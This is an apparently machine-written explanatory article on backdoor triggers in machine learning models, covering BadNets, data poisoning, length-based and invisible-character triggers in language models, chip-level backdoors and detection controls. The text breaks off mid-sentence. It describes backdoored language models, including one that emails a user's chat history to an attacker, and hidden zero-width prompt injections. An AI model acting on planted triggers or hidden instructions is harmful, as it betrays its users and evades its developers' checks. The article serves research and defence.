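# Inserting backdoor triggers into the inputs of machine learning models

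## How a trigger activates a backdoored model

A backdoor trigger is a feature of an input, such as a sticker on a road sign or a certain phrase in a text, that makes a machine learning model give an output an attacker chose in advance (the target output). It works only on a backdoored model, one that somebody has altered to behave normally on ordinary inputs and give the target output when the trigger is present. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction the model learned during training. Microsoft distinguishes it from malware hidden in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file and which scanners can search for. This kind of backdoor adds no code and is stored in the same weights the model uses to process ordinary inputs.

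The attacker first plants the backdoor, usually during training. Once the model is in use, the attacker inserts the trigger into an input.

### Training, inference and the routes in

An image classifier is a function $F_\Theta$ that takes an input $x$, here an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns one probability for each class it knows. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer. $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, mostly weights, of which a large network has millions. Training sets them. The developer collects examples $x_i$ with correct labels $z_i$ and runs a procedure that searches for the parameters with the smallest total error on those examples, where a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error on each one:

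$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

The developer then checks the model's accuracy on a validation set, which is made up of labelled examples held back from training. If the accuracy is high enough, the developer deploys the model with its weights fixed. Running the model on new inputs is called inference.

In a backdoored model the weights are some other set $\Theta'$, which satisfies two conditions at once. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, write them in a form close to this:

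$$F_{\Theta'}(x) = y, \qquad F_{\Theta'}(T(x)) = t$$

Here $F$ is the class the model picks, $y$ is the correct label, $t$ is the attacker's target class, and $T$ is the trigger function, which turns a clean input into a triggered one. A validation set holds only clean inputs, so it tests the first condition but not the second. A developer can therefore check a backdoored model in the usual way and find nothing wrong.

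Attackers have several ways of getting such weights into a model. With data poisoning, they slip altered examples into the training set, and the victim trains the model on them. An attacker who trains the model on the victim's behalf, as a dishonest cloud service could, or who uploads a ready-made model for others to download, can also change the training procedure or set weights by hand. Yu and colleagues add attacks on finished models, in which someone modifies parameters during distribution or flips individual bits while the model is running. An attacker could also change the network's architecture, or layout. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, sketch a design in which a second network beside the first detects the trigger and a merging layer then overrides the first network's answer. They rule this out for their own attack because the customer usually specifies the architecture.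 Instead, they investigate whether changing only the weights can make the customer's own network perform both the normal task and the backdoor behavior.

### BadNets

The 2017 BadNets experiments are simple enough to follow from end to end, and they already contain both stages. Yu and colleagues list BadNets among the earliest backdoor attacks. Their test collection holds more than 5,000 backdoored models with 20 types of trigger, many of them far subtler than those in BadNets.

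The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and his co-authors started with an ordinary network that read the digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They put the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the label they wanted the model to produce, added them to the training set, and retrained. In some runs they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which an attacker who controls the training could do.

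The 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, tests two attack goals. The first was to make the model misread triggered images of one digit as another chosen digit, and the researchers tried all 90 such pairs with the one-pixel trigger. The attack failed most often when turning 1 into 5, but even then only 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's answer. On clean images, the 90 models had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a model without a backdoor. The second goal was to shift every digit up by one, which requires the model to recognise the original digit correctly. The model did this with an average error of 0.56%, and its error on clean images was 0.48%.

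These attacks poisoned a large share of the training data. The researchers tested training sets in which 10%, 33% or 50% of the images contained the trigger. Raising the share made the backdoor more reliable and the model slightly worse on clean images, but 10% was enough for the attack to succeed.

The researchers acknowledge that digits are a toy problem, so they moved on to road signs. They trained a Faster-RCNN detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three categories: stop, speed-limit and warning. The detector first locates signs in a picture taken from a car and then classifies them. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note relative to the sign. The researchers pasted them digitally onto training images and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

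| Model | Triggered stop signs classified as speed-limit | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | not reported | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu et al. conclude from the averages that all three models would pass validation. The last column makes that a little less certain, because the model with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points on clean speed-limit signs, and a customer who checked each class separately might well have asked why.

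A sticker also covers part of a sign, which could confuse even a model without a backdoor. In a second version of the attack, the backdoor was meant to make the model assign any triggered sign to a randomly chosen wrong class, and the researchers ran a model without the backdoor on the same triggered images for comparison. The yellow square lowered that model's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% and the backdoored model's from 86.4% to 1.3%, so nearly all of the effect comes from the backdoor.

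The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because this was one photograph of one sign, it shows that a backdoor trained on digital stickers can respond to a real one on a sign, but not how often it does.

The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a new owner adapts the model. In the scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US model, keeps the layers that extract visual features, and retrains the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from one without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other adapted model. Retraining on clean signs had weakened the backdoor but not removed it. The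 researchers could also strengthen the backdoor by amplifying the neurons that responded to the trigger, though this reduced accuracy on clean signs.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers summarise experiments like these. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and it means something only beside the accuracy of an honest model on the same inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that receive the target output:

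$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } y \neq t \text{ and } F_{\Theta'}(T(x)) = t}{\text{number of inputs with } y \neq t}$$

A test set of 10,000 images split evenly among ten classes has 9,000 images outside the target class. If the experimenter adds the trigger to those 9,000 and the model assigns 8,730 of them to the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) is 8,730 / 9,000, or 97%.

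The attack success rate (ASR) excludes the 1,000 images of the target class because the target label is correct for them. A perfect model with no backdoor would ignore the trigger, yet it would score 10% if all 10,000 images were counted, or 33% if there were only three equal classes. Over the other classes alone, it would score zero, as it should. Including the target class inflates the ASR most for weak attacks. A backdoor that redirects 4,500 of the other 9,000 images has an ASR of 50%, but including the target class would raise it to 55%.

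ASR and clean accuracy are each of little use alone. A broken model that labels every input "speed limit" has an ASR of 100% if that is the target class, but its low clean accuracy shows that it is broken. Even when ASR is calculated correctly, it is above zero in practice for a model without a backdoor, because some of the model's mistakes fall in the target class. Running such a model on the same triggered inputs, as Gu and his co-authors did in the random-class experiment, measures this baseline.

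Comparing the BadNets figures with later ones requires some care because some of them cover fewer classes than an ASR measured over every class except the target. The 90.3% for the yellow square covers only stop signs, and each of the 90 digit experiments started from a single digit. In the experiment that shifted all digits up by one, each digit had its own target, so no class needed to be left out.

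### The entry in MITRE ATLAS

Security specialists also treat the second stage as a separate attack technique. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a public catalogue called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, together with mitigations. The technique "Insert Backdoor Trigger" (AML.T0043.004) has been in the catalogue since May 2021.

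In the July 2026 data, the MITRE ATLAS (2026) entry describes an adversary who puts a "perceptual trigger" into the data that a model receives at inference. People may be unable to perceive this trigger, or they may perceive it without finding it obvious, and the attacker must combine this technique with another, "Poison AI Model". BadNets has the same two parts: retraining poisons the model, and the Post-it note is the trigger in the inference data. *Poison Training Data*, a copy of a related ATLAS entry in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences, also links the two. The attacker embeds a vulnerability through the training data and later activates it with inputs that contain the trigger.

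ATLAS lists the trigger under a broader technique, "Craft Adversarial Data", which covers any input modified to produce a desired effect in a model. Of the five entries under that heading, only the trigger is described as requiring a poisoned model. The other four are ways of making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit errors that a model has without a planted backdoor. For instance, an attacker with full access to the model can compute the alteration directly, and an attacker without it can use trial and error.

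MITRE limits the entry to "Predictive AI", a label it uses alongside "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". But language models can also have backdoors, and Microsoft describes some that respond to phrases.

Each technique also has a maturity grade, which reflects the strength of the evidence that it works or has been used. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has been shown to work in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or on a realistic AI-enabled system, and "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. "Insert Backdoor Trigger" is graded "Demonstrated". ATLAS has included a case study of a backdoor attack on models in mobile apps since the release described in MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021).

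The broader technique "Craft Adversarial Data" and the entry for manual trial and error are both graded "Realized", but inserting a backdoor trigger is graded only "Demonstrated". This means the July 2026 data record no real-world attacker doing it. Such attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because a backdoored model passes ordinary tests and a victim may put a triggered error down to chance. The grade may also have changed since July, as Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so newer editions may well exist.

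## What counts as a backdoor trigger

Researchers have used "trigger" for stickers, phrases, invisible characters and the length of a text. Some also write about backdoors in models that nobody has altered. A definition should make clear which of these cases it includes.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, offer a formal definition for classifiers. For a model $F$ and a target class $t$, a trigger is a function $T$ that satisfies two conditions:

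$$d(T(x), x) \le \varepsilon_1, \qquad P\big(F(T(x)) = t\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon_2$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are small positive constants. In words, $T$ changes the input only slightly, and the model then almost always gives the target class. The attack success rate is an estimate of $1 - \varepsilon_2$.

One example is Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern $\tau$ into every image, so that $T(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\tau$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a pixel of 0.4 under a white part of the pattern becomes 0.46.

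The distance condition excludes some obvious triggers. The single-pixel trigger in BadNets turns a dark pixel bright. If $d$ is the largest change to any pixel, as it is for Blend, the triggered digit is about as far from the original as an image can be. If $d$ is the number of changed pixels, the distance is only 1 out of a possible 784. Abad and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with WaNet, an attack that warps the image, because it is not always possible to name a distance under which such a change is small. The size of a change doesn't determine whether it is a trigger, though it affects whether people notice it.

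The two conditions also cover things that are not triggers. For the broken model that labels everything "speed limit", leaving the image unchanged satisfies both, with a distance of zero. The definition does not require a planted backdoor, normal behaviour on other inputs, or an attacker who chooses $T$ in advance, though Abad and colleagues describe all three elsewhere in their paper.

### Four conditions

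A fuller definition compares two systems. Let $S$ be the system that produces the output, which may include more than the model, and let $S_0$ be its honest counterpart, the same system without the attacker's alteration. $T$ is a backdoor trigger for the target output $t$ if these conditions hold:

- Planting: somebody altered $S$, and this alteration is the reason $S$ responds to $T$. The honest system $S_0$ gives $t$ on triggered inputs about as rarely as its ordinary errors would suggest.
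- Activation: $S(T(x)) = t$ for a large share of the inputs whose correct output is something else.
- Normal behaviour: $S(x) = S_0(x)$ for nearly all inputs without the trigger.
- Prior choice: the attacker had settled on $T$ and $t$ by the time the alteration was complete.

The activation condition sets no fixed threshold because researchers do not follow one. Abad and colleagues' own WaNet backdoor succeeded on only 60.29% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. That rate is far above chance but hardly "almost always". The target can also depend on the input, as in the BadNets experiment where the target for each digit was the next digit up.

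Normal behaviour is also a matter of degree and, like clean accuracy, is measured against the honest system. Without the requirement of normal behaviour, the broken road-sign model would count as backdoored if somebody had broken it on purpose.

The best support for the planting condition comes from cryptography. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) calls the first definition of a neural network backdoor informal and credits Goldwasser and colleagues with the first formal definition of an undetectable one. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), defines a backdoor as two algorithms. Backdoor produces a model and a secret key, and Activate takes an input and the key and returns a changed input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) restates the requirement that the backdoored model's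 label for the changed input must differ from the honest model's label for the original.

Activate may use the key to change each input differently, so the attacker only has to fix the rule in advance, not one pattern. But Goldwasser and colleagues allow the key to contain a copy of the model, which its holder could search for ordinary weaknesses. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this by requiring that the key give its holder significantly more power than anyone without it has, even someone who can read the model's weights. An ordinary weakness would not qualify, because anyone with the weights can look for it.

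Prior choice is the most debatable of the four conditions. Abad and colleagues searched finished backdoored models and found patterns that differed from the original trigger but still activated the backdoor, which they call "alternative triggers". These patterns can satisfy the other three conditions, and they matter to defenders because someone who doesn't know the original trigger could use one to activate the backdoor. But the attacker never chose them, and a model may have a great many. It seems clearer to keep calling them "alternative triggers" and reserve "trigger" for the pattern or rule that the attacker planted.

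### The control test and four lookalikes

A researcher can test the planting condition with the control used in BadNets, which is to run a clean model on the triggered inputs. Ideally, the clean model was trained in the same way as the backdoored model except for the attacker's alteration. If only the backdoored model often gives the target output, the alteration explains the difference. In Abad and colleagues' control, for example, clean models assigned triggered images to the target class about as often as chance would predict. If both models often give the target output, the pattern exploits something the alteration didn't create.

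A researcher who planted the backdoor can easily run this test, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has no clean version to compare it with. A different clean model for the same task is an imperfect substitute because it makes different mistakes.

An adversarial example fails the planting condition because it exploits errors that nobody planted. Adversarial examples are harder to distinguish from backdoor triggers when the model has a backdoor. Abad and colleagues ran a standard adversarial attack on a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8/255. The attack moved 98.18% of the images into the target class. They warn against concluding from this figure alone that the attack used the backdoor. If the target class is "dog", a change to a picture of a cat might activate the backdoor, or it might add features that the model normally associates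 with dogs.

A universal adversarial perturbation resembles a trigger more closely, because one pattern causes errors on many inputs. An attacker can compute it in advance and reuse it. If it steers most inputs to a single class and is faint enough, it meets both of Abad and colleagues' formal conditions. It differs from a trigger only in that no one planted the model's response to it, so the way to tell the two apart is the control test, where a universal perturbation also works on the clean model.

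In a prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. The model complies because its ordinary training taught it to follow instructions. Nobody has planted a backdoor, and the attacker can change the command at any time. Many text triggers for backdoors, however, are meaningless strings such as "cf", which are linked to the output only through the attacker's training. This difference is only a rough guide because some backdoors respond to natural phrases.

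An accidental spurious cue can work inside the model in exactly the same way as a planted trigger. Suppose that nearly all the ships in a training set are on open water, and the classifier learns to label any picture of open water "ship". The cue activates reliably, but nobody planted or chose it. The control test needs care here, because a second model trained on the same photographs would learn the same cue. The water would count as a trigger only if an attacker had selected the photographs to teach the model this cue, and the weights might be identical in either case. Inspecting the model could therefore reveal the cue without revealing whether anyone intended it.

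### Length and invisible characters

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as its trigger, so the text needs no particular content. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it needs information about their positions to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Long inputs therefore produce different internal signals from short ones. The researchers added training examples of a chosen length with the target label, and the model learned to give that label to any input of that length. The trigger can be an exact number of tokens, a range or a minimum.

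When the trigger was an exact length, a version of Google's Gemma-3 model gave the target label to 96.88% of triggered news articles, compared with 25% for a clean model. The clean model's figure looks high because Wen and colleagues did not exclude articles that belonged to the target topic, which was one of four. Accuracy on articles without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point.

They also tested what the model was responding to. They took a model whose trigger was an input length of at least 90 tokens and gave it articles of 30 to 60 tokens, changing only the position numbers attached to the tokens. Adding 40 or 80 to every number left the rate of target labels at 24.2%. Doubling the gaps between the numbers raised it to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Padding a short article with 50 blank tokens that the model ignores had no effect. So the backdoor responds to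 how far apart the tokens appear to be, which in normal use depends on the length of the text.

The four conditions cover this case if "inputs without the trigger" means inputs outside the chosen range of lengths. But the function $T$ becomes a little artificial, since a user can just write a long message. It is better to think of the trigger as a property of inputs and of $T$ as any way of giving an input that property. A speaker's voice can be a trigger in the same sense.

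In one scenario that Wen and colleagues demonstrate, a conversation grows past the length threshold by itself, and the model then attempts to email the chat history to the attacker. They call this a proof of concept and say that its reliability depends on the model and the setup. No attacker has to be present at inference, whereas the MITRE ATLAS entry describes an adversary who adds a trigger to the data. Screening messages for strange text would not help, and neither would keeping attackers away from the model. However, a length trigger is harder to keep secret than a sticker, because a developer whose validation set happened to contain enough long inputs would see the wrong answers.

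Invisible and look-alike characters change the content the computer reads, but not what a person sees. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, gives every character a number. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different numbers, and a "zero-width space" has a number but no visible shape. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used look-alike characters as triggers. *BadNL* (2020), a framework for backdoors in text models, lists several zero-width characters that an attacker could use. If the attacker trained the model to respond to these characters, all four conditions can hold. The distance between the original and the triggered text is zero on the screen but more than zero in the file, which is another reason to leave distance out of the definition.

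The same characters also disrupt models without a backdoor. According to *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), the model has no entry for the odd character in its vocabulary, so it replaces the word with an "unknown" token or splits it into the wrong pieces. In that paper's experiments, an automated search often altered names and main verbs, which hid the most important words from the model. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identifies 24 zero-width characters that can interfere with text models in this way. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that invisible and look-alike characters sent in text messages reached real phones intact, and that the text looked the same on Android and iOS.

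A high success rate for a Unicode trigger is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the researchers also report the clean model's rate. For example, if a spam filter has only two labels and breaking up the suspicious words makes a message look harmless, even a clean filter could quite often give the target label "not spam".

Zero-width characters can also carry a prompt injection. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) encodes instructions in them, using eight for each letter or space, so "Reply VIOLET" becomes 96 invisible characters. The paper tests whether language models decode and obey the hidden text, and some runs give the models an explanation of the code. A model that obeyed would be following an instruction, which doesn't require a planted backdoor. A zero-width space can therefore be part of a trigger, an adversarial example or a prompt injection, so the character alone isn't enough to tell them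 apart.

### Backdoors that need a second part

Some backdoors do nothing until the altered model is combined with another component. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, in which a user downloads a large image model and learns a "prompt" for a new task without changing the model's weights. Here the prompt is a frame of pixels that surrounds every input image. The attacker supplies the model but cannot influence the user's frame, so the attacker prepares by alternating between learning a practice frame on similar data and training the backdoor into the model with that frame in place.

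The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 224-by-224-pixel image. On CIFAR-10, one backdoored model with a newly learned frame had an attack success rate of 98.66%, against 12.44% for a clean model with its own frame. Yang and colleagues also tested the frame and the square separately. The backdoored models classified images well when only the frame was added. When only the square was added, the attack success rate on the models' original task of sorting images into 1,000 classes was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model.

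The definition covers BadBone if $S$ is the model together with the frame. Only the square is the trigger, because the user made the frame and it surrounds every image, including those that the system classifies correctly. A second key can also be part of the trigger. Wen and colleagues built a version of their attack that needs the input both to contain the string "cf" and to be long enough. Somebody who tests for BadBone by putting the square on images and running the downloaded model by itself will find nothing, and has to repeat the test after customising the model.

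*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) divides the backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it. In the simplest version, the attacker edits one neuron in the first layer, which computes a weighted sum of pixel values. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero outside a trigger square of 3 by 3 pixels, then adjusts the remaining weights so that the sum exceeds a threshold only when the trigger is present. This edit alone is too small to change the model's answer. But a hidden circuit on the chip monitors the neuron, and when the neuron's value exceeds the threshold, a second circuit adds a large amount to the target class's score.

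The altered model gave the target class for at most 0.6% of triggered images on an ordinary chip and for 100% on the malicious chip. BadNets had outlined a similar division of labour inside the network itself.

By the four conditions, the HAMLOCK model and chip together are backdoored, but the model alone is not, because the trigger does not activate anything in it. A laboratory that tests only the model file could truthfully certify it as free of backdoors, and the buyer could still receive a backdoored device. The obvious control is to run the altered model on an ordinary chip. A complete set of controls would also run an unaltered model on the malicious chip.

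### Backdoor claims about unaltered models

Once $S$ can include a chip, it is less obvious where the system ends. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, present AnyDoor, an attack on models that answer questions about images. The attacker leaves the model $M$ alone and computes one pattern $A$ to add to every image $V$. The pattern should make no difference to an ordinary question $Q$, but it should produce a chosen harmful output when the question contains a trigger word:

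$$M(A(V), Q) = M(V, Q), \qquad M(A(V), T(Q)) = \text{harmful output}$$

Lu and colleagues argue that this keeps the distinctive feature of a backdoor, which is that the attacker sets up the effect at one time and activates it at another. In an ordinary adversarial attack, both happen at once. In one test, the pattern was a narrow border around the image and the trigger was the word "SUDO". The model LLaVA-1.5 produced the exact target sentence for 89.5% of triggered questions. Normal behaviour was less well preserved, as the model's answers without the trigger scored about 73 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with its usual answers.

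Whether the definition covers AnyDoor depends on where the attacker puts the pattern. If the attacker edits each image, the pattern and the word are both parts of the input to an unmodified model, and the planting condition fails. Lu and colleagues also suggest sticking the pattern onto a robot's camera. This would alter the installed system, much as the HAMLOCK attacker alters the chip, and would affect every later image. "SUDO" would then be a trigger, but for a backdoored system rather than a backdoored model. Lu and colleagues describe their camera demonstrations as primarily conceptual, so this version remains a proposal. If it worked, the remedy would be to clean the lens, because the attack would leave no trace in the model's weights or training data.

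*Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) presents BADAAS, a tool that searches for a mask, a set of changes to regions of an image, that makes an existing classifier perform a different task. The attacker only needs to send images to the classifier and read its answers. In one experiment, Cerreta and Costa put a mask on handwritten letters and gave them to a digit classifier, reading "4" as A and "8" as B. This identified the letters with 96.45% accuracy. They then used a classifier for unsafe images to sort photographs of faces by the dataset's labels. Over three runs for each task, it separated faces labelled black and white with 73% to 86% accuracy, compared with 64% to 66% for age and gender, where guessing would give 50%.

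Cerreta and Costa say that the tool activates a backdoor already latent in the model's biases. The planting condition fails here because the victim's classifier is the clean model. The attack is closer to adversarial reprogramming, in which a change to the inputs makes an unaltered model do a different task. Cerreta and Costa distinguish BADAAS from earlier reprogramming by its limited access to the model, its simpler masks and its use of existing biases. These differences concern how the attacker finds and exploits a weakness, and none involves altering the model.

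The choice of word affects what the owner of such a classifier should do. Looking for poisoned data or tampered weights would waste time, but monitoring queries might help, because the search sends the classifier about ten million of them. Other users get the same answers as before. If an exploitable bias were enough to count as a backdoor, many honestly trained classifiers would have one, and finding a backdoor would no longer be evidence of tampering.

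## Why a small change can override the rest of the input

One trigger that Abad and colleagues tested was a white square covering 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. A backdoored model gave the target label to 97.30% of the images with the square, even though the other pixels still showed a cat or a truck. In the poisoned training data, the square had predicted the target label better than anything else in the picture. The model also adds up evidence to choose a label, so one feature with a very large weight can outweigh all the others.

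### The trigger as a shortcut

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of them carry the square, and all 5,000 are labeled "airplane" (class 0), so the square always predicts "airplane" in this training set. Natural features are less reliable, since blue sky, for example, also appears behind birds. Researchers call such an easy, reliable cue a shortcut.

The training arithmetic explains why the shortcut becomes so strong. The earlier layers of a network turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its feature vector $\varphi(x)$. The last layer gives each class $c$ a score by multiplying each feature by a weight for that class and adding the results, which is written $w_c \cdot \varphi(x)$ if we leave out a constant. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities $p_c(x)$. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, a training step changes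 the last layer's weights like this:

$$w_c \leftarrow w_c + \eta \sum_x \big(\mathbb{1}[z(x) = c] - p_c(x)\big)\,\varphi(x)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, $z(x)$ is the training label, and $\mathbb{1}[z(x)=c]$ is 1 if the label is $c$ and 0 otherwise. The large bracket is positive for the labeled class and negative for every other class.

When the model trains on a poisoned picture of a cat labeled "airplane", the update adds a fraction of the picture's feature values to the airplane weights and subtracts a fraction from the cat weights. This changes the weights on both fur and the square. The thousands of clean cat pictures in the training set move the fur weights back the other way, but no clean image contains the square, so nothing cancels the changes to its weights. Those changes accumulate until the model is nearly certain of the target label on poisoned images, when the updates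 from those images become close to zero. The earlier layers learn from the same errors, so they can also come to respond strongly to the square.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, tracked how a network trained on CIFAR-10 learned a BadNets trigger. They estimated the mutual information between the images and the last hidden layer, which measures how much the layer's values reveal about the image. The network learned the poisoned images quickly at the start of training. The layer also held more information about them than about clean images, and this difference lasted into the later phases of training.

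Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the layer having to represent both the trigger and the original picture. Mutual information measures only the amount of information, so it can't confirm what the extra information is about. But the explanation fits the BadNets experiment in which the trigger shifted every digit's label up by one, because the model still had to recognise the original digit even though the trigger changed its answer.

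### A worked example

Suppose a road-sign classifier has three classes and four features, which measure how strongly an image shows an octagon, digits, a diamond and the trigger. (Real features rarely have such clear meanings.) A clean stop sign has the feature vector (4, 1, 1, 0). Adding the trigger shifts this vector by $d = (0, 0, 0, 4)$ to (4, 1, 1, 4).

| Class | Weights on the four features | Clean score | Triggered score |
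|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 0, 0, −1 | 8 | 4 |
| Speed limit | 0, 2, 0, 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Warning | 0, 0, 2, −1 | 2 | −2 |

Softmax gives "stop" a probability of 99.5% on the clean sign and "speed limit" a probability of 99.8% on the triggered sign. On the triggered sign, the octagon feature is still 4 and contributes the same 8 points to "stop", but the trigger subtracts 4 points from "stop" and adds 8 to "speed limit".

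The same shift works on other signs. A clean warning sign with the vector (1, 1, 4, 0) scores 2, 2 and 8, and with the trigger it scores −2, 10 and 4. In general, a shift $d$ moves the target class $t$ above the correct class $y$ when

$$(w_t - w_y) \cdot d \;>\; (w_y - w_t) \cdot \varphi(x)$$

The right-hand side is the correct class's lead on the clean image, which is 6 for the stop sign. The left-hand side is 12 and doesn't depend on the image. A shift large enough to overcome the largest lead among a class's images therefore overcomes the rest.

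The model's answer changes over a fairly narrow range of the shift. The probability that it labels the stop sign "speed limit" is about 5% with a quarter of the shift, 50% with half, and 95% with three quarters.

A backdoor trigger makes only a small change to the pixels, but the network's many layers can amplify a pattern before it reaches the last layer. Training on poisoned data adjusts those layers to amplify the trigger.

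### Spare capacity

The model in this example has room for a backdoor because clean signs never use the fourth feature, so that feature's weights can take any value without affecting accuracy on them. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this idea into a general condition.

Manoj and Blum consider tasks with two classes, where the learner chooses from a set of rules. The memorization capacity is the largest number of separate groups of inputs that the learner could label in any way, with one label per group, while still agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary data with probability 1. They apply this measure to the groups that an attacker could create by adding an allowed trigger to ordinary inputs. If the capacity for these groups is at least one, a poisoning attack exists that gives the model a backdoor, but if it is zero, no such attack can meet their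 criteria. A capacity of $k$ allows $k$ triggers at once.

In the linear case, $n$ numbers describe each input, but ordinary data occupy only $s$ dimensions of that space. The capacity is then at least $n - s$. The road-sign features have $n = 4$ and $s = 3$, which leaves one spare dimension (though with three classes the example goes slightly beyond the theorem). When $n$ is much larger than $s$, the attacker doesn't even need to know what the data look like. A random direction is very likely to work as a trigger if $n$ is at least of the order of

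$$\frac{s \log(s/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure and $\gamma$ is the distance between the data and the boundary that separates the two classes. The number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum require doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. In a huge training set, the poisoned share can be tiny.

They also describe a case with no spare capacity, in which the possible rules are flat boundaries through a fixed point and ordinary data fill a solid region on both sides of the correct boundary. Any change to the boundary then misclassifies some ordinary inputs. But this protection depends on the rules being simple. Even when ordinary data fill an entire interval, rules that can switch labels more often than the correct rule may still have spare capacity.

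Manoj and Blum assume a learner that finds a rule that makes no errors on the training data, and their examples are much simpler than an image network. Their theory explains why a network with many unused directions could hold a backdoor, but it doesn't show how much spare capacity a particular network has.

### Planted features and natural ones

The training formula does not depend on who put a feature into the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

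In one example, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the trained model more likely to answer "cat". Pictures of cats in hats are unusual, but they can also occur in data nobody has tampered with, and "cat" is the correct label for them. In another example, the researchers left the training data unchanged, and pasting a tennis ball into a picture could still make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made "deer" a more likely answer.

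Khaddaj and colleagues say that most definitions would count the tennis ball as a backdoor attack. Under the definition used here, it is an accidental cue, like the open water behind the ships, but someone who has only the images and labels can't tell whether a cue was accidental or planted.

Khaddaj and colleagues support the claim with examples rather than a proof covering all possible data, but the examples are enough to rule out a test that works on every dataset without further assumptions. They propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. If $g(k)$ is the average output on these examples after training with $k$ of them, the feature's strength is $g(k+1) - g(k)$.

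The attacker can't weaken the trigger too much, because the backdoor works only if the model responds strongly to it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if some natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. This seems reasonable for somebody who wants a robust model, but less so for an investigator who wants to know whether anybody tampered with the data.

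### The backdoor direction

The worked example assumed that the trigger adds the same shift to every image. Abad and colleagues tested something close to this in real networks. They used the output of the layer just before the final classification, which has 512 features, and computed the mean feature vector $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ of correctly classified clean images. They then added the original trigger to the same images and computed the mean again. The backdoor direction is the difference between the two means, scaled to length 1:

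$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}} \rVert_2}$$

They also multiplied this direction by the weights of the last layer. The result was large and positive for the target class and small for the other classes, much as in the road-sign table.

To test the direction, they took 100 clean CIFAR-10 images and moved their feature vectors along it without changing any pixels. For each image, let $s$ be the distance by which the trigger moves that image's features. The altered vector is then

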